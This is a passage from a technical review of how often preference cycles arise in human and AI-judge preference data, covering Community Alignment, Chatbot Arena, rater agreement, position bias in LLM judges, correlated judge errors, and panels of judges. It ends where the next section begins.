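Community Alignment looks like the most promising dataset for measuring how often cycles occur. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced it, describes it as the first preference dataset in which many people judge the same prompts, apart from one that covers only safety. Its 3,603 raters come from five countries, and each prompt has four answers, three of them written by a model instructed to make them differ. HH-RLHF and PRISM have one rater per prompt, and HH-RLHF doesn't identify its raters.

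Community Alignment's raters choose the best of four answers rather than comparing answers in pairs. Researchers turn each choice into three pairwise labels, one for the chosen answer over each of the others. For example, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) expands 3,144 choices into 9,432 comparisons. The rejected answers are never compared with one another, so no rater's labels cover all three pairs among any three answers.

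Pooling the raters fills in the missing pairs but still can't produce a cycle. Suppose everyone sees the same four answers and chooses one. When A and B are compared, each rater who chose A adds a label for A, each rater who chose B adds one for B, and the others add nothing. The margin of A over B is therefore the number of raters who chose A minus the number who chose B. The same holds for every pair, so the pairwise results always match the ranking of answers by how many raters chose them.

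The choices can even hide a cycle in the raters' full rankings. Suppose the earlier blocs, with 45%, 30% and 25% of the raters and the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, all put D last. Their rankings form a cycle in which C beats A by 55–45. But their first choices give A 45%, B 30% and C 25%, so the pairwise labels form a consistent order with A ahead of C.

The form of the question, rather than the number of raters, prevents a useful estimate of how often cycles occur. If the same people had ranked all four answers, the 2,582 prompts would have provided 10,328 closed triples, which would be enough. For instance, if 5% of prompts had a cycle, the standard error would be about 0.4 percentage points.

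### Cycles among models' overall results

Chatbot Arena can show cycles among models because different users compare different pairs. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) analysed 33,000 of its conversations, involving 20 models, and found a cycle among three of them. The model gpt4all-13b-snoozy beat RWKV-4-Raven-14B, which beat chatglm-6b, which beat gpt4all-13b-snoozy.

*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports that preferences among the same three models violate weak stochastic transitivity in Chatbot Arena data. It probably uses the same votes, so it adds little independent evidence. GPT-4 was preferred to every other selected model in that analysis, so it is the Condorcet winner and the cycle doesn't affect which model is best.

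A single cycle doesn't show how common cycles are. Twenty models form 1,140 triples, and this one appears in the 2023 analysis as an example, not as the result of a complete count. Sampling error could also explain it. The 33,000 conversations average about 174 for each of the 190 pairs of models, including ties. With that many votes, a model with a true lead of 52–48 would finish behind about 30% of the time. If 20 of the 1,140 triples consisted of nearly tied models, chance alone would produce about five cycles.

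The baseline cycle rate for three practically tied models is 25%, rather than the 8.8% expected under impartial culture. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that its site had collected about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users by January 2024, or fewer than three per user. Users also write their own prompts, so hardly anyone judges all three pairs of models on the same question. Even if each user is consistent, that does little to link the results for different pairs. The site collects more votes on pairs of models with similar performance, which should reduce false cycles where they are most likely.

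*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes later votes from the site, now called LMArena. It uses a maximal lottery, which assigns probabilities to models so that a model drawn at random is at least as likely to win as to lose against any fixed rival. On the pooled votes, the lottery gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a probability of 1. This is possible only if no other model beats it, so there was no cycle at the top, though there may have been cycles lower down.

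The same paper illustrates its method with a diagram of a cycle among Spanish-speaking users, but the numbers are invented. Each of the three models beats the next 80–20, so the majority shares add up to 240%, more than the 200% that users with consistent rankings could produce. The real votes suggest that preferences differ between groups. When Khalaf and colleagues divided users by language and looked for a mixture that would do well in every group, the result contained four models instead of one. Differences like these could create blocs, but they produce a cycle only if the blocs hold the right combination of rankings.

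#### Why models can cycle when answers do not

Suppose model A is best at coding, B at creative writing and C at factual questions. Every rater ranks the answers ABC on coding prompts, BCA on writing prompts and CAB on factual ones. If each kind makes up a third of the prompts, then overall A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 67–33. This cycle comes from pooling the prompts, since the raters all give the same ranking on any single prompt.

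Conversely, every prompt can have a cycle even though the models tie overall. This happens if raters prefer A's answer to B's, B's to C's and C's to A's on half of the prompts, and have the opposite preferences on the rest. The labels that developers use for training usually compare answers to the same prompt, so a cycle on a leaderboard is weak evidence about cycles in those labels.

### What does agreement between raters imply?

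Agreement rates are easier to find, and they can be used to estimate how many cycles would appear by accident. Suppose the population has a consistent order for three answers, with majorities of the same size on all three pairs, and a different rater labels each pair. If two raters agree on a pair with probability a, then

chance of a cyclic triple = (1 − a)/2.

As shown earlier, a consistent population produces an apparent cycle with probability p(1 − p), where p is the chance that a sampled label follows the majority. That is half of 2p(1 − p), the probability that two raters disagree.

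Bai and colleagues (2022), who collected HH-RLHF, reported about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) reported about 73% agreement between researchers on OpenAI's summaries. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared labels from people working without AI tools against labels that annotators had verified under a strict protocol. The two sets of labels matched on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones.

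| Comparison | Agreement | Cyclic triples with one label per pair | With three labels per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, researchers and crowdworkers | 63% | 18.5% | 13% |
| OpenAI summaries, researchers | 73% | 13.5% | 6% |
| Skywork, subjective pairs | 76% | 12% | 5% |
| Skywork, objective pairs | 81% | 9.5% | 3% |

The last two columns are calculations from the agreement rates, not counts of cycles in the datasets. They show that a dataset with one label per pair could have 10% to 20% cyclic triples even if the population had no cycles. The Skywork rows are based on the assumption that the verified labels come from one more fallible rater. If those labels were always correct, the rates with one label per pair would rise to 18% for subjective pairs and 15% for objective ones.

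Unequal majorities usually lower the cycle rates. In the Bradley–Terry example, the majorities are 75%, 75% and 90%, and average agreement is 69%. The formula gives a cycle rate of 15.5% for that level of agreement, but the true rate is 11.25% because the top answer seldom loses to the bottom one.

An agreement rate doesn't show whether raters disagree because they have firm but different preferences or because they are guessing. An analyst could separate these cases by asking some raters to label all three pairs in a set of three items. A rater with a firm ranking would never produce a cycle alone, while a rater who chose at random for each pair would produce one 25% of the time.

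#### Inconsistent answers and different criteria

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many annotations don't express a preference. People may answer because the task requires it, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever seems relevant. In the paper's analysis of PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts.

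The measure of inconsistency captures whether people respond similarly under equivalent conditions, not how often cycles occur. It suggests that some majorities are fragile. If pairwise majorities reversed at the same rate as this inconsistency, and independently of one another, about 15% of consistent triples would become cycles.

Ghafouri and colleagues also describe a problem that cannot be detected by repeating questions. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable, and each could still give the same answers every time. Like the blocs that valued accuracy, brevity and tone, these annotators could produce a majority cycle without anyone making a mistake. Clearer instructions might remove the cycle by getting everyone to apply the same criterion.

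Biases that people share, such as a preference for answers that agree with the user, could also matter. In the English part of Community Alignment that *From Preference Data to Personalization* examined, raters chose the answer that agreed more with the user in 16.5% of comparisons and the one that agreed less in 15.7%, with no difference in the rest. These raters evidently had no strong general preference for agreement, but an average can't rule out errors that favour agreement on some pairs and disagreement on others.

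### Cycles made by switching criteria

Researchers who want to train a model on cyclic preferences need examples, and some have constructed them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, made theirs from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which a language model, GPT-4, rated answers for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. The procedure was roughly as follows:

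1. Take three answers to the same prompt.
2. Compare A with B on one criterion, such as honesty.
3. Compare B with C on another, such as helpfulness.
4. Compare C with A on honesty again, or on a third criterion.
5. Keep the triple if the results form a cycle.

The four resulting datasets have between 216 and 363 instances each. They are useful for testing whether a model can represent a cycle, and Zhang and colleagues' new model predicted all the labels correctly. They don't show how often cycles occur, because the researchers selected triples that had one. The ratings also came from a model rather than from people.

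Cycles are very easy to find if the criterion can change from one pair of answers to the next. Suppose two criteria rank three answers independently and at random. Some choice of criterion for each pair will produce a cycle if the second criterion ranks the first's bottom answer above its top answer, which happens half the time. With four unrelated criteria, a cycle is possible 93% of the time. UltraFeedback's ratings are related, so the real share will be lower, but it would still measure how much the criteria disagree, not how often anyone has cyclic preferences.

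Zhang and colleagues also present two examples from UltraFeedback as evidence that cycles can occur without a change of criteria. In one, the prompt asks for the history of the Mississippi Arts Center in Jackson, and the answers have these ratings:

| Answer | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

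They argue that A is preferred to B for its accuracy, that some evaluators would prefer B to C because B discusses the right institution, and that others would prefer C to A because C is thorough. Each comparison uses a different criterion, and they give no evaluator votes to support any of them. The first reason also conflicts with the ratings, which put B above A for truthfulness.

If each criterion counts as one vote, C beats B by 3–1 and A by 2–1, and A and B tie, so C is the Condorcet winner and there is no cycle. The second example, about a school cooking competition, also has no cycle by this count, because B and C both beat A and tie with each other. Different evaluators could still form a cycle over these answers, but detecting it would require their votes.

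### Treating cycles as errors

Liu and colleagues took the opposite approach with Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models (models that score answers). They aimed to find contradictory labels and correct them or give them less weight. They do agree that human preferences are often intransitive, and they expect cycles when answers are nearly tied, a subjective question has several good answers, or groups of annotators disagree.

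The researchers began with 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. More than 99% of the samples contain prompts or answers written by language models. In the first stage, language models tagged pairs by task, objectivity and controversy, and wrote guidelines for judging each one. Human annotators checked some of the pairs, using search engines and AI tools where needed, and discarded those they couldn't decide. The researchers then looked for more pairs like those their current reward model got wrong, because contradictory labels tend to be more common among such pairs.

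The second stage was automatic. Liu and colleagues trained a "gold" reward model on the human-verified labels. They kept a pair if its label agreed with this model and with either their best earlier reward model or a panel of AI judges. About 26 million pairs remained after the whole process.

A filter that removes labels that disagree with a reward model's scores cannot retain a complete cycle. The model gives each answer to a prompt a single score, so its rankings of three answers are always consistent. If A is labeled better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, at least one label must disagree with the scores. Removing that label is sensible if it was a mistake, but if the cycle came from three groups of people with different priorities, the filter would remove a real preference.

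The reported results suggest that many of the original labels were mistaken. The filtering had 86% agreement on the pairs it kept and 92% on the pairs whose labels it reversed. Adding reversed pairs from the discarded data raised the average score of the best 8-billion-parameter model on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. However, agreement rates don't measure how many cycles the data contain, and a model can't score higher for representing a real cycle on a benchmark that marks one answer in each pair as better. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol may miss minority preferences and that they did not rigorously check the reversed labels.

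The guidelines could also introduce shared errors. Annotators who follow the same instructions for a pair will agree more often, but if a model wrote a misleading instruction, they may all choose the wrong answer. In a check of 500 samples, people rated the guidelines 4.03 out of 5 on average, so most were good but probably not all.

### Are individual people intransitive?

The best-known evidence of individual inconsistency comes from choices between gambles. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Amos Tversky (1969) asked people to choose repeatedly between pairs drawn from five gambles. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less but had one more chance in 24, so the last offered an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Tversky expected the choices to form a cycle. People would ignore the small difference in odds between neighbouring gambles and choose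 the larger prize, but they would choose the last gamble over the first because that difference in odds was too large to ignore.

Several participants showed this pattern, but Tversky had chosen the eight participants from a group of 18 after a preliminary session because they seemed likely to show it. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how common the pattern is.

In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober (2011) re-examined data from Tversky and more than 20 other studies. Someone whose ranking changes over time can fail the usual test of weak stochastic transitivity, even if the ranking is consistent at each point. Regenwetter and his colleagues therefore tested whether the choices could have come from a mixture of consistent rankings, and found that in many of the studies they could.

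This reply weakens the case that individuals are often intransitive, but it doesn't rule out majority cycles. People with consistent but differing rankings can still produce one, as Condorcet's voters do. If people do follow Tversky's rule, it could also affect a whole group in the same way. Suppose slightly more than half of a group follow the rule and the rest always choose the gamble with the better odds. A majority would then prefer the larger prize in each neighbouring pair, but everyone would prefer the last gamble to the first, which completes a cycle. With chatbot answers, length could have the same effect as the odds if raters overlook small differences in length but react to large ones.

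## How often do AI judges produce cycles, alone and in panels?

An AI judge can label all three pairs in a triple at little cost, so researchers have counted its cycles directly. Published rates for single judges range from 0.25% to more than 80%, largely because the studies count different things. On the strictest count, GPT-4-Turbo produced a cycle on at most 2.9% of prompts. None of these studies reports how often a panel's majority forms a cycle, so panel rates have to be inferred from how models share errors.

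When one judge labels all three pairs, a cycle is an individual inconsistency. It becomes a majority cycle only if the pooled verdicts of several judges still contain it.

### One judge and three answers

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. For each instruction, they took answers from three chatbots and asked the judge to compare each pair twice in each order. They averaged the probabilities the judge gave each answer and called the pair a tie if the average fell between 0.475 and 0.525.

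They chose four sets of chatbots, some far apart in quality and others closely matched. The win rates in brackets come from AlpacaEval's leaderboard.

| Chatbots compared | GPT-4-Turbo, no tie band | GPT-4-Turbo, tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, tie band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (51.3%), Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Mistral-7B (14.7%) | 0.25% | 3.98% | 1.12% | 21.37% |
| GPT-4o (51.3%), Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Claude 3 Sonnet (25.6%) | 1.24% | 5.96% | 0.25% | 22.48% |
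| Yi-34B (29.7%), Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Mistral-7B (14.7%) | 0.99% | 3.98% | 1.86% | 22.86% |
| Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Claude 3 Sonnet (25.6%), GPT-4 (22.1%) | 2.86% | 8.45% | 1.99% | 20.87% |

With the tie band, the percentages include other violations of transitivity as well as cycles. Three pairs that can each end in a win, a loss or a tie have 27 possible outcomes. Of these, 14 violate transitivity, but only two are cycles. Another violation is a tie between A and B, a tie between B and C, and a win for A over C, as one would expect from a judge that misses small differences. If all 27 outcomes were equally likely, 52% would be violations, compared with 25% when every pair has a winner. Without the band, exact ties are very rare, so the percentages in those columns are close to true cycle rates.

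By that count, GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles on 2 of 805 instructions in the first set and on 23 in the last, where the chatbots were closely matched. When Xu and colleagues examined every triple among 20 chatbots, violations were again most common among chatbots of similar quality.

GPT-3.5-Turbo looks far worse with the tie band but about as good without it. On more than 96% of instructions, its verdict on at least one pair changed with the order of the answers, so averaging the two orders left most preferences close to one-half. Xu and colleagues suspect that the small remaining preferences reflect other fixed biases, such as favouring long answers, and that these happen to be transitive. A judge that always chose the longer answer would never produce a cycle, so a low cycle rate is poor evidence of good judgement.

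A strong position bias can also create violations within the tie band when the judge's underlying preferences are consistent. Suppose that, without the bias, the judge's preferences follow a single set of Bradley–Terry scores, so that it prefers A to B 60% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and therefore A to C 69% of the time. If being shown first multiplies an answer's odds by 20, these preferences shrink to 51.9%, 51.9% and 54.0% when averaged over both orders. A then ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C, which is a violation.

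#### Prompts

Xu and colleagues tried six prompts on the most closely matched set, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Some required written reasoning before the verdict, and some included a checklist of yes-or-no questions about the instruction.

| Prompt | Instructions with no order effect | Violations, tie band | Violations, no tie band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 217 | 68 | 23 |
| Verdict with checklist | 227 | 64 | 23 |
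| Reasoning first | 301 | 153 | 47 |
| Reasoning and checklist | 268 | 177 | 52 |
| Reasoning, judge may declare a tie | 210 | 144 | 92 |
| Reasoning and checklist, judge may declare a tie | 181 | 193 | 139 |

With the checklist alone, violations fell from 68 to 64, a difference that could easily be chance. Written reasoning made the judge less sensitive to the order of the answers but roughly doubled the violations. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning brings out the judge's own criteria, which may conflict with one another or with the checklist. Averaging the two orders may also contribute, because a judge tends to be almost certain of its verdict after writing out its reasoning. When the two orders produce opposite verdicts, the average is close to one-half, and a tiny fluctuation decides which answer comes out ahead.

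#### Leaderboards

AlpacaEval ranks chatbots by how often its judge prefers their answers to those of one baseline, GPT-4-Turbo. Xu and colleagues used each of 20 chatbots as the baseline in turn, producing 20 rankings. Only 20% of the chatbots held the same position in all 20, and on average two rankings gave 61% of the chatbots the same position.

They attribute this to non-transitivity, but a ranking can change without a cycle. In their data, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. A score model would predict that GPT-4-Turbo also beats Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but the observed figure was 72%. Departures this small, or sampling error, can reorder closely matched chatbots.

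No three chatbots formed a cycle in their overall results. One cycle appeared when Xu and colleagues used a single verdict per comparison, with the answers in random order. Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B. Cycles on single prompts therefore seem to mostly cancel out over 805 instructions, provided the judge sees the answers in both orders.

Their remedy for leaderboards is to compare every chatbot with every other and fit Bradley–Terry scores to the results. After an adjustment for answer length, this ranking put 13 of the 190 pairs of chatbots in a different order from Chatbot Arena's human votes, compared with 17 for AlpacaEval's method. Matching each new chatbot with those closest to it in score reduces the number of comparisons from 19 to about five on a leaderboard of 20.

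### A graph for each question

Much higher rates, some above 80%, come from Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*. They also used AlpacaEval, with answers from 21 chatbots, but drew a graph for each question:

1. Each answer is a point, and the judge compares every pair in both orders.
2. If the two verdicts agree, an arrow runs from the losing answer to the winning one. If they conflict, arrows run both ways, which represents a tie.
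3. An algorithm finds groups of three or more answers in which the arrows lead from any member to any other, leaving out groups where every pair is tied.
4. The non-transitivity rate is the share of all answers that belong to such a group.

With three answers, this picks out the same 14 patterns as Xu and colleagues' rule. But the test questions had seven answers each, and in a longer list one inconsistency can spread to every answer. Suppose a judge orders all seven answers perfectly, except that its verdict on the best and the worst depends on which is shown first. The arrows then connect all seven answers, so the rate is 100%, although only five of the 35 triples violate transitivity and none of them is a cycle. If every verdict were a coin toss, the rate would be over 99%.

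Yu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Max, a large model, to label comparisons among 14 of the chatbots, and trained smaller judges on its labels. They tested the judges on the other seven chatbots. The figures below are averages over AlpacaEval's five groups of questions.

| Judge | Answers in non-transitive groups |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max | 68.0% |
| Auto-J 13B, an existing specialist judge | 56.6% |
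| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before training | 81.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on all labels | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on filtered labels | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before training | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on all labels | 60.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on filtered labels | 48.1% |

To filter the labels, Yu and colleagues ranked the answers in each non-transitive group by their number of wins, then discarded every label that conflicted with the ranking. About 80% of the labels remained. Discarding a random 20% instead had little effect, so the benefit came from the choice of labels. Agreement between the Qwen judge and human annotators rose slightly, from 66.5% to 67.1%.

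The filter may work mainly by reducing position bias. When a pair's two orders produce conflicting verdicts, at most one verdict can fit the new ranking, so the filter discards at least half of those labels. A judge trained on the remaining labels is trained on fewer order-dependent verdicts. Since these verdicts also count as ties in the graph, the non-transitivity rate would fall even if the number of true cycles stayed the same.

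### Other tasks and measures

All the judges described so far are older than the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, so newer judges may produce cycles at different rates. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) reviews work on sorting search results, where researchers have found more intransitivity with smaller models and with complex or subjective tasks. A document can be relevant to a difficult query in several ways, so a judge may use different kinds of relevance in different comparisons.

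In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to make higher-stakes decisions about which of two homeless households should receive housing first, or which of two emergency patients needed care sooner. They sampled 40% of the pairs and counted cycles among the closed triples, then repeated the process and compared the resulting rankings.

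Llama had the fewest cycles on all four datasets. Qwen had the most on three of them, but its rankings varied the least between runs on all four. Avoiding cycles is therefore separate from ranking consistently across runs. A judge that produced exactly the same cycles every time would also produce the same final ranking every time.

Pokharel and colleagues also report that the share of cyclic triples stayed about the same as they included more items. They contrast this with a Bradley–Terry model with equally spaced scores, where the share falls towards zero because most of the added pairs are far apart. The contrast is weaker than it looks because they drew the smaller sets at random from the full set, and under any model a random subset has, on average, the same share of cyclic triples as the full set. New items that extended the range of quality might have lowered the share.

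*TrustJudge* (2025) uses another measure, the non-transitivity ratio, which is the share of sets of k answers that contain a violation. The ratio depends heavily on k. If 3% of triples are cycles and there are no ties, between 6% and 12% of sets of four answers contain a cycle, because each set has four triples and at most two of them can be cycles.

### Causes of cycles in a single judge

#### Position bias

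If a judge always prefers the first answer it sees, its labels depend only on the order in which the answers are shown. If an analyst shows it A then B, B then C, and C then A, it prefers A over B, B over C and C over A, which is a cycle. If the last pair is shown as A then C instead, the labels form the ranking A, B, C. When the order of each pair is chosen at random, two of the eight equally likely arrangements produce a cycle, so the chance is 25%.

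A milder bias produces fewer cycles. Suppose the judge ranks the answers A, B, C on quality, but picks whichever answer comes first on a random fifth of comparisons. If the order within each pair is random, each label is wrong 10% of the time, and 9% of triples form a cycle. If the analyst always presented the pairs as A–B, B–C and C–A, the rate would be 20%, because the first two labels would always be right and the third would be wrong whenever the bias took effect.

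Judging both orders removes this problem. The judge that always picks the first answer now gives each side one verdict on every pair, so all three pairs tie and the analyst can see that its verdicts carry no information. If the judge reports probabilities, and position raises or lowers the odds by a constant factor, the average of the two orders still favours the answer the judge would have chosen without the bias. When Xu and colleagues used both orders instead of a random one, GPT-4-Turbo's violations fell by between 17% and 44%, with the smallest reduction for the most closely matched chatbots.

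Judging each pair in both orders doesn't remove biases unrelated to position. If a judge prefers C to A because C is much longer, it will prefer C whichever comes first. Judging both orders can also replace cycles with ties, and GPT-3.5-Turbo had slightly more violations within the tie band with both orders than with random orders.

Xu and colleagues found that nearly all violations occurred on instructions where the order of the answers changed at least one verdict. With the verdict-only prompt and the most closely matched chatbots, 67 of the 68 violations occurred on the 588 such instructions, and one occurred on the other 217. This doesn't prove that position bias caused the 67. Order is most likely to change a verdict when two answers are close in quality, and close answers would produce more cycles even without position bias.

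#### Near-ties

When a judge cannot tell two answers apart but has to choose, its verdict is close to a coin toss. Suppose it cannot separate A from B or B from C, but reliably picks A over C. A cycle then occurs if it picks C over B and B over A, which happens a quarter of the time, as often as if it had guessed on all three pairs. If only one pair is a toss-up, such as A and B, and the judge ranks both above C, no cycle is possible.

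Yu and colleagues compare this to a row of colours that shade from yellow to orange, where neighbouring colours look the same but the two ends look different. Allowing ties would remove the forced guesses, but two ties and a win still count as a violation under the broader definitions. This may be one reason violations rose when the prompt allowed ties.

#### Shifting or conflicting criteria

A judge can also produce a cycle without any randomness. In another example from Yu and colleagues, a judge considers rigour, richness and vividness, and prefers whichever answer is better on two of the three:

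| | Most | Middle | Least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigour | A | B | C |
| Richness | B | C | A |
| Vividness | C | A | B |

Answer A beats B on rigour and vividness, B beats C on rigour and richness, and C beats A on richness and vividness. This is Condorcet's paradox within a single judge, with three criteria in place of three voters. Repeating the comparisons or swapping the order of the answers would reproduce the cycle. Scoring each answer on each criterion and adding the scores would remove it, but that requires deciding how much weight each criterion gets.

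*Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats criteria as voters in real benchmark data. It takes six measures of language models' performance, including accuracy, running time and length of output, and uses three at a time as voters on which model is better. It finds that cycles are widespread once accuracy and efficiency are combined. However, it classes a subject as cyclic if any of the 20 possible sets of three measures produces a cycle among any three models, so with ten models each subject would have 2,400 chances to count as cyclic. The result shows how easily conflicting criteria can produce cycles, but it can't be compared with a judge's cycle rate.

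#### Random sampling

Language models usually sample their words from a probability distribution, so the same question can produce different verdicts. If a judge's probabilities come from a fixed set of scores, cycles among verdicts given once per pair are noise, and taking the majority of many repeated verdicts on each pair will produce one ranking.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes instead that some of the inconsistency may arise because a model has several coherent orderings and follows different ones on different occasions. If those orderings match the rankings of Condorcet's three voters and occur equally often, the totals form a cycle, and more repetitions make the cycle clearer. Asking for a complete ranking on each run would help distinguish this from noise, because the same few rankings would recur.

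*Voting with the Graph* (2025), by contrast, treats most cycles as random errors that a developer should filter out before training. Its theoretical guarantees assume that a true ranking exists. The paper concedes that answers with different strengths, such as accuracy and creativity, can lead to genuine cycles, and suggests that a consensus of several judges might separate these from noise. That would work only if the judges did not share their errors.

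### Do different models make the same errors?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied correlated errors on a larger scale than anyone had before. They measured how often two models that were both wrong had picked the same wrong option. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard.

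When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between models with the same architecture. It also rose with accuracy, even after allowing for company and architecture, so picking the best model from each company does not produce an independent panel. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

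Part of this agreement may come from the questions, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. The figures are also hard to apply to pairwise labels, because with only two answers to choose from, two judges that are both wrong always agree. The relevant figure for a panel is how often its judges are wrong on the same pair, which Hossain and colleagues measured.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for the fact that accurate models agree often simply by being right. For verdicts with two options and no probabilities, their measure reduces to

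(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two independent judges that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of pairs. If they actually agree on 91%, the measure is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5.

Goel and colleagues applied the full measure, which also uses the models' probabilities, to 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, and harder questions accounted for little of this trend. Goel and colleagues warn that the trend could undermine juries of language models by making their members less independent.

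Nine models also judged 39 others, deciding whether written answers were correct without seeing the solutions. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. The correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjustment for the accuracy of the model being judged. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test, against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

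Favouritism of this kind need not cause cycles. If a judge gives every Qwen answer the same bonus, each answer's score rises against all rivals and the judge's preferences remain consistent. The same applies to a third dataset in Kim and colleagues' study, in which 20 models scored how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The models' departures from human ratings had a typical correlation of about 0.65, but because every model gave scores, an overrated résumé simply ranks too high. These are shared errors about individual items, whereas only shared errors about particular pairs push a panel towards a cycle, and neither study was designed to detect those.

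### What pooling does to cycles

Suppose three answers have a correct order, and each judge labels each pair separately and is wrong 20% of the time. How much a panel helps depends on how the judges' errors are related. The table gives, for three cases, the chance that the majority's labels form a cycle.

| Judges in the panel | Independent errors | Shared errors on single pairs | Shared wrong rankings |
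|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% | 16.0% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 9.3% | 11.6% | 4.1% |
| 9 | 1.9% | 9.2% | 0.2% |
| No limit | 0% | 9.0% | 0% |

In the middle column, a shared bias reverses the correct label on a random tenth of pairs, and each judge departs from the panel's common view 12.5% of the time. In the last column, judges depart from the common view equally often, but that view is always a ranking, which may be wrong. If the wrong rankings also reverse a tenth of labels on each pair, the correlation between two judges' errors is 0.32 in both columns. This is close to the 0.36 in *SynthAVE* and the 0.39 in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Those figures are therefore as consistent with a panel that almost never has a cycle as with one that has a cycle on 9% of triples. When the answers are evenly matched, shared errors on single pairs can raise the cycle rate in a large panel to nearly 25%.

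Xu and colleagues averaged four verdicts from the same judge, which produced fewer violations than single verdicts did for GPT-4-Turbo. But the four verdicts reflect the same training and, apart from position bias, the same biases, so the result doesn't show how much adding other models would help.

Researchers have proposed panels as a remedy for cycles. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* lists pooling several models as an existing way to reduce intransitivity. *Who can we trust?* (2026) calls inconsistent cycles a pervasive problem and combines several judges after estimating each one's reliability. Giving less weight to unreliable judges should reduce cycles caused by their individual noise, but it cannot correct an error that every judge makes.

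None of the studies of AI judges described above compares the cycle rate of a panel's majority with the rates of its members. A panel of different models will probably have fewer cycles than a typical member, but adding judges will probably stop helping once most of the remaining cycles come from errors the judges share on single pairs. Nobody knows how many cycles would remain at that point. A panel of perfectly consistent judges could have more cycles than its members, as Condorcet's voters do, if the judges weigh accuracy, brevity and tone differently.

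The order in which an analyst presents the answers affects which errors the judges share. Suppose that all judges choose the first answer when a pair is close. If the analyst shows the whole panel the same random order for each pair, every judge errs in the same direction, and pooling their votes does not remove the position bias. If each judge gets its own random order, the bias favours each answer about half of the time and tends to cancel. Showing every judge both orders requires twice as many judgments but cancels the bias more reliably.

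An experiment on a benchmark like AlpacaEval could estimate the shared part directly. Several judges from different companies would label all three pairs in the same triples of answers, in both orders, to see whether their cycles coincide. If two judges each had cycles on 3% of the 805 instructions and their errors were independent, they should have the same cycle on fewer than one instruction. Near-ties would raise that number, since the same triples would be difficult for both judges. But under a score model such as Bradley–Terry, independent errors make the two directions of a cycle equally likely, so when both judges had a cycle, the directions should match only half the time. A much higher rate would be evidence of shared errors on particular pairs, or of shared criteria.

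## What do cyclic labels do to a model trained on them?

Developers usually train chatbots on preference labels through reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first fit a reward model to the labels, then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Because a reward model gives each answer a single score, it cannot reproduce a cycle. Training on cyclic labels still produces scores, but they depend on how often each pair appears in the data.

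### Three answers with one score each

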